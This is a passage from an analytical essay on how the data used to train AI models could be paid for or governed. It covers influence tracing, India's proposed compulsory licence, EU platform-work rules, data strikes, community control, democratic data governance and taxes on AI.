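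Tyler Chang and colleagues compared tracing facts by influence with tracing them by keyword search in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They tested a refined influence method on a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. The influence method was best at finding text that made the model more likely to output a fact, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding text that contained the fact. Some influential passages didn't contain the fact and only reinforced a name or a type of answer. Paying writers by influence could therefore reward someone other than the writer readers would want to see named.

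Farrell and Shalizi, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, say in *AI as social technology* (2026) that, with the right access, one can trace a model's output back to source texts and their authors. They cite Grosse's team, but the claim is too confident, given the errors that later studies found. Duplicates also make tracing harder. If two websites carry the adviser's letter, removing either copy may not change the output, a problem that Shapley shares try to solve. And when a model has trained on text from another model, it may not be possible to trace its output past that text to the original sources.

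Mestre can't use any of these tools from outside Anthropic, because the company doesn't publish its training data. But his question is much narrower than Lanier's. An auditor working on Anthropic's computers could search the data for the Copenhagen team's notes without an influence function. The nickname "jumbotron" would be a poor search term because it also means a giant stadium screen, but gene names and unpublished sentences would work. Finding the notes would show that Claude could have learned from them, but working out whether it did would still require the harder calculation.

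## What each account of extraction asks of law and policy

An auditor could search Anthropic's training data for the Copenhagen team's notes only if the company agreed or a law required it. Several governments have passed or proposed laws about the data used in AI, and people want different laws depending on what they think has gone wrong.

If training is theft, developers need licences. If supplying data is unpaid or underpaid work, the people who do it need wages and a way to bargain. Critics who see data extraction as colonial want communities to control what data is taken from them, and those who see it as privatising a commons want taxes or public ownership. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks data about one person gives companies power over other people, which calls for democratic rules more than individual consent.

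| Complaint | Measure | Who pays | Who receives | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | India's proposed compulsory licence | AI developers | Owners of registered works | A royalty collective and the courts |
| Underpaid work | EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms | Platform workers in the EU | National authorities and courts |
| Colonial taking | Benefit-sharing, which India applies to biological resources | Companies that use the resource | The communities it comes from | A national authority |
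| Privatised commons | California's "data dividend" idea | Technology companies | Residents | Never settled |
| Power over other people | German works councils' say over monitoring | Employers | The whole workforce | Labour courts |

### What a developer has to disclose

Most of these remedies need some information about what data a developer used. The EU's AI Act requires the training summaries that Anthropic and others publish. According to its preamble, a summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights without learning the developer's secrets. Developers bear the cost of producing the summaries, and nobody receives any money. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

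EU copyright law lets a poet opt her work out of commercial AI training, for example with a machine-readable notice on her website. But she probably won't find out if a developer ignores the notice, because developers' summaries of their training data rarely identify individual sites.

How much disclosure a law needs depends on the remedy. To check whether a developer respected her refusal, the poet needs something close to a list of every page the developer copied. Rough proportions are enough to divide a royalty between music and books. A tax on the developer's revenue requires no disclosure of training data.

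### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a licence for AI training that copyright owners couldn't refuse. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted a copyright exception that would let them train for free, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. A majority of the committee rejected both. It thought free training would leave creators with no way to seek payment, and that voluntary licences could mean negotiating with a billion copyright owners.

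Under the scheme in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully. They would pay for it as follows:

1. A government-appointed committee sets a percentage of each developer's gross global revenue from the AI systems it trained on copyrighted works. It reviews the rate every three years, and anyone affected can challenge it in court.
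2. The developer pays once a year, starting when it earns revenue, to a new non-profit body called the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Developers already selling trained systems pay too.
3. The developer files a short form describing the kinds of data it used. The collective divides the money among classes of work, such as text, music and film, in proportion to their use.
4. One organisation for each class passes the money on to owners who have registered their works, including owners who aren't its members.

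The committee didn't choose a rate, but it mentioned an earlier Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a developer with $10 billion in global revenue would owe $200 million a year. If half of this went to text, the average payment per text would be $100 if owners had registered a million texts, and $10 if they had registered ten million.

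How much each class of work receives depends heavily on how the collective measures use. If it goes by file size, one five-gigabyte film counts as much as 5,000 one-megabyte novels. The committee considered using Shapley values to pay contributors according to what they add, but doubted that these values could capture what happens inside a neural network. A flat rate avoids that calculation. It also means that the payment to books as a class doesn't depend on whether they improved the model.

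Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, expects big music labels and publishers to receive nearly all the benefit. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) describes two features of the plan that support this. Only registered works earn anything, and the collective may sort works into high, medium and low value using measures such as market share. The committee would put government-nominated representatives of trades without a copyright society on the collective's board, but a folk singer in such a trade would still have to hear about the scheme, register her songs and hope they were rated high-value.

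People who think training is theft may also object to the compulsory licence, because it would force authors to license their work. According to SpicyIP, Spain had already drafted a milder plan that let authors opt out and limited payments to three years. It failed after a severe backlash, and an informal survey found that authors would rather not license their work to AI developers at all. SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* raises a similar objection on behalf of programmers, many of whom share code on condition that anyone who builds on it shares the result. A compulsory licence would let companies ignore that condition.

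Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute, would instead let owners of public web pages opt out and leave private collections to commercial deals. The committee answers that opting out mainly helps large companies, because small creators may not know they can do it and cannot check whether it worked. That is a good criticism of relying on opt-outs alone, but it doesn't justify taking the option away from people who know about it.

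The licence is still a proposal. The public could comment until 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. In July the Delhi High Court refused to order a temporary halt to OpenAI's alleged use of articles from the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally held the training to be fair dealing, India's narrower equivalent of fair use. He added that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources.

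His remark about cost is an argument against thousands of separate licences, and the committee proposed a single one partly to avoid them. The provisional finding on fair dealing is a bigger problem for that proposal. Scaria had already asked how the government could impose a licence for something that may not infringe copyright. Parliament could still change the law, but there is little sign of urgency. The committee had promised a second paper by February, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it hadn't prepared one.

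### Employment rights for data workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive might help a worker who spends six unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks, whereas copyright does nothing for her. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. An Outlier worker in Lyon who won that status could claim the French minimum wage and argue that it covers her waiting time.

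The directive also restricts how software manages workers. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their personal beliefs. According to *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, these rules give platform workers more protection than any other workers in the EU.

Platforms would pay the wages, social contributions and administrative costs, though they might pass some of this on to AI developers. National labour authorities, data protection regulators and courts would enforce the directive. It sets no rate of pay and doesn't cover María's family in Venezuela.

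It also leaves out ordinary employees. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) cites a survey in which 42.3% of EU workers said that software influences how their work is managed. Most of these workers can rely only on the GDPR and national employment law. The researchers found little enforcement of workers' data rights in ten EU countries, and most of the cases they found concerned older technology such as cameras and email. In another survey they cite, 69% of managers said their management software used no personal data about workers, which is hard to believe.

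Even successful enforcement may change little. Uber and Ola drivers went to court under the GDPR and won access to information about how the companies set pay and dismissed people. *Data Laws at Work* argues that they couldn't use this information to get better conditions. A driver who learns that software offers her the lowest fare she is likely to accept still needs the money. The essay therefore recommends banning harmful practices, as older workplace laws did, instead of requiring companies to explain them. The directive's ban on processing emotional data is one such rule, but much of the rest of the directive relies on disclosing information.

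The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, has worked on rules that could reach further. In 2025 its members chose to draft a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final decision for their June 2026 conference. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. A freelance labeller in Nairobi would benefit only if Kenya ratified the convention and made platforms based in California comply. Even then, those platforms could move their tasks elsewhere.

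### Bargaining over data

People who supply data without being employees can't rely on employment law, but they might still bargain as a group. Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li propose a way to do this in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Journalists, researchers, artists or ordinary users would hand their data rights to an organisation they trust, which would negotiate with AI companies. It could ask for money, reports on how a company used the data, or limits on what the resulting model may do.

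Suppose 3,000 freelance science writers form such an organisation. It asks a developer for $6 million a year and a promise not to sell a product that imitates members' styles. The developer will agree only if it can't get the articles any other way, so the writers also have to stop publishing them on open web pages.

The writers may also break the law by agreeing on a price. In the United States, employees can bargain together, but competition law generally treats independent sellers who do so as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create a "safe harbor" to protect such groups.

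The plan builds on the researchers' argument that cheap copying drives the price of information towards zero. They also assume that regulation alone will fall short because AI companies have so much political influence, and that people supply better data when they share in the gains. The last assumption is plausible for specialists, but evidence from Bing's loyalty points suggests that sharing the gains would matter less for ordinary searches. Prewitt works for the campaign group RadicalxChange, which has a stake in the idea.

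India's committee rejected collective licensing partly because the licensing organisations might hold out for excessive royalties, which it worried start-ups couldn't afford. Vincent and colleagues agree that a strong collective could refuse to license its members' work, but they want producers to have that power because they worry about writers who can't get paid.

### How many people a data strike needs

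A group that wants to bargain with a company needs leverage, such as the threat of a data strike, in which people stop supplying data to the company, delete what they have already supplied, or both. Some Stack Overflow users tried this in 2024, deleting or defacing their posts after the site agreed to supply their answers to OpenAI. The site restored the posts and suspended some of the users' accounts. Its terms gave it a permanent licence to the posts, so the users had no legal right to withdraw them.

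In an earlier paper, *"Data Strikes"* (2019), Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against software that recommends films from users' ratings. They found that strikes could be effective and could add to the pressure of an ordinary boycott, though organisers would face difficult trade-offs.

Strikers can do more by also giving their data to a competitor. In a 2021 paper on "conscious data contribution", Vincent and Hecht simulated users who sent their data to a small competitor of a large company. In some cases, contributions from 20% of users took the competitor 80% of the way to the large company's best performance. A system gains most from the first data it receives, so the same records help a newcomer much more than they help a company that already has plenty.

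This also makes strikes against language models difficult. Suppose a model's error is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of training data. Losing 30% of the data would raise the error by only about 4%, because 0.7^(−0.1) is about 1.04. Raising it by 10% would require removing about 61% of the data. The exponent is only an illustration, but real models improve slowly with more data in much the same way. The simulations of film ratings are therefore probably too optimistic a guide to strikes against chatbots.

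A small group can have more power than a large one if its data is hard to replace. A few hundred cardiologists who refused to correct medical answers would probably trouble a developer more than a million people who stopped posting holiday photos. A strike affects the next model but doesn't undo training that has already happened, so the company has time to find other sources.

### Control for the community the data came from

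Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2019) argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* that individual choices, such as deleting an app, can do little about what they call data colonialism. They see the GDPR as an important symbolic challenge to the idea that companies may process whatever data they like, but they think it relies too heavily on consent. Few people can give meaningful consent when a company combines their records with those of millions of others to reach conclusions nobody foresaw.

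Couldry and Mejias discuss Julie Cohen's proposal for "semantic discontinuity", which would limit how companies combine separate sets of data. For example, a supermarket and a pharmacy could each keep records of a customer but couldn't join them to guess that she was pregnant. Couldry and Mejias support the principle but ask how it could become law when many companies collect data in order to combine it.

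Cohen's rule would limit companies everywhere, whereas local control would give a particular community the right to decide. Te Hiku Media's licence does this for recordings of Māori speech, but it depends on the community already holding the data. An Indian law does something similar for plants and other biological resources. Companies that use them commercially must pay a set percentage of the product's factory price, and the DPIIT committee mentions this as a precedent for its royalty.

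A law on this model could require a company to get permission from a language community before training on its recordings, then share the proceeds. Such a law would be harder to apply to language than to plants, because a plant grows in a particular place, while people all over the world post in Hindi, on servers in many countries. It would also be hard for anyone to speak for several hundred million Hindi speakers. The government might offer to, but a state that controls its citizens' data can also use it against them.

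Local control can also conflict with the licence that India's committee proposed. If a small community put its songs online for its own members, a developer with lawful access could train on them and the community couldn't refuse. To keep developers out, the community would have to put the songs behind a password or paywall. Someone who mainly objects to outsiders taking what belongs to a community might reasonably see the licence as legalising that taking.

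Scaria mentions another weakness in the committee's claim to speak for India. Nearly all of the 43 academic works it cites are by authors based abroad, which he finds worrying for a country that hopes to set the agenda for the Global South.

### Viljoen's case for democratic rules

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen distinguishes two relationships that data creates. The vertical one, which most privacy law deals with, is between a person and the company that collects her data. The horizontal one is between her and other people who resemble her in some way that the data reveals.

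Suppose 500 Outlier workers let the platform time all their work in return for a bonus. The platform learns that most tasks take 12 minutes and cuts the limit from 20 minutes to 12. A woman who refused to be timed has to meet the new limit too, so her job is worse even though she gave up no data. The platform would still have complied with a rule requiring consent or payment for data, because the 500 workers it timed agreed and were paid.

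Economists who study data externalities mostly ask how they distort prices. Viljoen instead argues that everyone whose life the data will affect should have a say, through democratic institutions. Giving people ownership of their records wouldn't achieve this, because the 500 could sell theirs without asking the woman who refused.

Viljoen's theory can justify collecting more data. A city might gather travel records from every taxi company to plan its bus routes, even if some passengers would have refused. Viljoen judges data collection by whether its purpose is legitimate and whether the people affected had a part in choosing that purpose.

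German employment law is a working example, though Viljoen didn't devise it. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two can't agree, a conciliation board decides. At a German company, the council could have accepted the recordings on condition that nobody used them to set time limits. The employer pays the council's costs, and the labour courts can stop an employer that ignores the council.

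A works council represents one company's employees, who mostly know their jobs and have to live with the result. Facebook's users have nothing comparable, and an election among hundreds of millions of people could easily produce low turnout and a few organised factions. A majority can also agree to something that harms a minority, such as sharing records that mostly expose migrants, so democratic rules would still need individual rights that a vote couldn't remove. Viljoen's argument is strongest where people already have an institution they can hold to account.

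### Dividends, taxes and public shares

In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, California's new governor, told state legislators that consumers should share in the wealth that companies create from their data. He said he had asked his staff to develop a "data dividend". The idea resembles Alaska's yearly payment to every eligible resident from a public fund built from oil revenue. Newsom didn't say how much Californians would receive or exactly who would pay, and California passed no dividend law in the next few years.

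California has about 39 million people, so a dividend of even $100 each would cost $3.9 billion a year. It would also be a poor way to reward contributors, because payment would depend on where people live. A Kenyan who wrote a useful programming manual would get nothing, even though a Californian who had never been online would get the full amount. A dividend makes more sense as a way to share the benefits of a common resource among citizens, as Alaska does, than as payment for data.

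In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that taxes on AI can discourage harm by making companies pay for it, redistribute gains to people AI has made worse off, and fund the regulators who oversee the industry. Each purpose suits a different tax. A tax on data centres' electricity encourages them to use less, but it is poorly suited to helping illustrators, because a company's electricity use is a poor guide to whose pictures it copied. A tax on profits or shares would work better for redistribution.

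Some of these ideas have reached legislatures. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of some of their stock to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure, with contributions from technology companies.

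A one-time stock tax is the closest of these to public ownership. It could raise money from a company that makes no profit yet, as the plan in Anthropic's equity memo would have done. The public would gain if the shares rose and lose if they fell. The government would also own part of an industry it has to regulate.

Taxes have practical advantages over the other remedies. Governments already have agencies that audit companies, and Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes in the Senate. A tax also avoids the dispute over whether training is fair use, because governments can tax lawful activity. Scaria thinks India's licence is in effect a tax on AI developers, and that an explicit tax could benefit everyone instead of a few large copyright holders.

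But the legislature decides who receives the revenue from a tax, so a novelist who wants payment for her book may see the money spent on a power grid instead. Faivre and Cen also accept that companies may pass the cost on to customers or move to places with lower taxes, and that it is hard to define which activities count as AI. They consider taxes a poor answer to violations of rights, such as loss of privacy. A company could pay the tax and continue to expose medical records.

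### Small companies, national borders and firms that already have the data

A common objection to all of these measures is that large companies can afford them and small ones can't. India's committee took this seriously, and its licence has no upfront fee. At a rate of 2%, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would owe $20,000. Many businesses could manage that, but because the charge is on revenue, a start-up would owe it even if it lost money. India's technology ministry suggested exempting developers below a certain revenue. Most of the committee thought this unnecessary because small companies would pay small amounts, but an exemption would cost creators very little and could save a struggling start-up.

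Developers can also move to a country with weaker rules. Tying the charge to sales, as India's plan does, gives them less reason to move their training, because they still owe money if they want Indian customers. The EU has applied the GDPR to foreign companies on a similar principle. But India's plan takes a share of global revenue, so if 20 countries each charged 2% this way, a developer would owe 40% of its global revenue. Each country could charge a share of domestic revenue instead, but India would then collect much less, because many of ChatGPT's Indian users don't pay for it.

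The payments may be too small to matter to most people. A European Parliament study that the committee cites recommends the lowest royalty rate that keeps people producing new work, with regular reviews. On this view, a $10 payment fails only if writers stop writing, and Scaria points out that the committee has no evidence that AI is reducing the supply of new work. This reasoning won't satisfy someone who thinks she is owed money for what a company has already taken.

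Consent rules can also entrench companies that already hold data, which could even use their existing models to generate synthetic training text. In response, the committee proposes giving newcomers the same access as everyone else and making established developers pay for models they already sell.

This weakens the objection, though charging established companies doesn't remove the lead they gained. The objection is also a poor argument against letting individuals refuse. The experiment that left out opted-out websites suggests that losing one poet's work would barely affect a newcomer, so protecting competition doesn't require overriding her refusal. The argument is much stronger against letting a few owners of very large collections, such as medical publishers, refuse everyone except their favoured partner.

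### "Extraction" in laws and official reports

The critics' term "extraction" appears in at least one government document. DPIIT's paper summarises a study by outside experts for the European Parliament, according to which Europe's opt-out system legitimises "a systemic extraction of protected content". But neither the Parliament nor the Indian government adopted the phrase as law, and the committee explains its own proposal in terms of fair compensation, lower transaction costs and access to data.

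In European law, the word "extraction" is much older and usually neutral. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits "extractions" from works for text and data mining, and the term there covers the copying that critics complain about. A 1996 directive lets whoever invested in compiling a database prevent others from extracting a substantial part of it, but gives no share of that right to the people whose details are in the database.

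Scholars and campaigners are still the main users of the term "data colonialism". Couldry and Mejias welcomed a 2018 UN report on privacy for paying more attention to companies than the 2014 edition had, but objected that it never challenged corporate data collection itself. The GDPR begins by calling data protection a fundamental right, and the Platform Work Directive is about working conditions. Both laws include some of what critics want, but neither is based on their theory of why it is needed.
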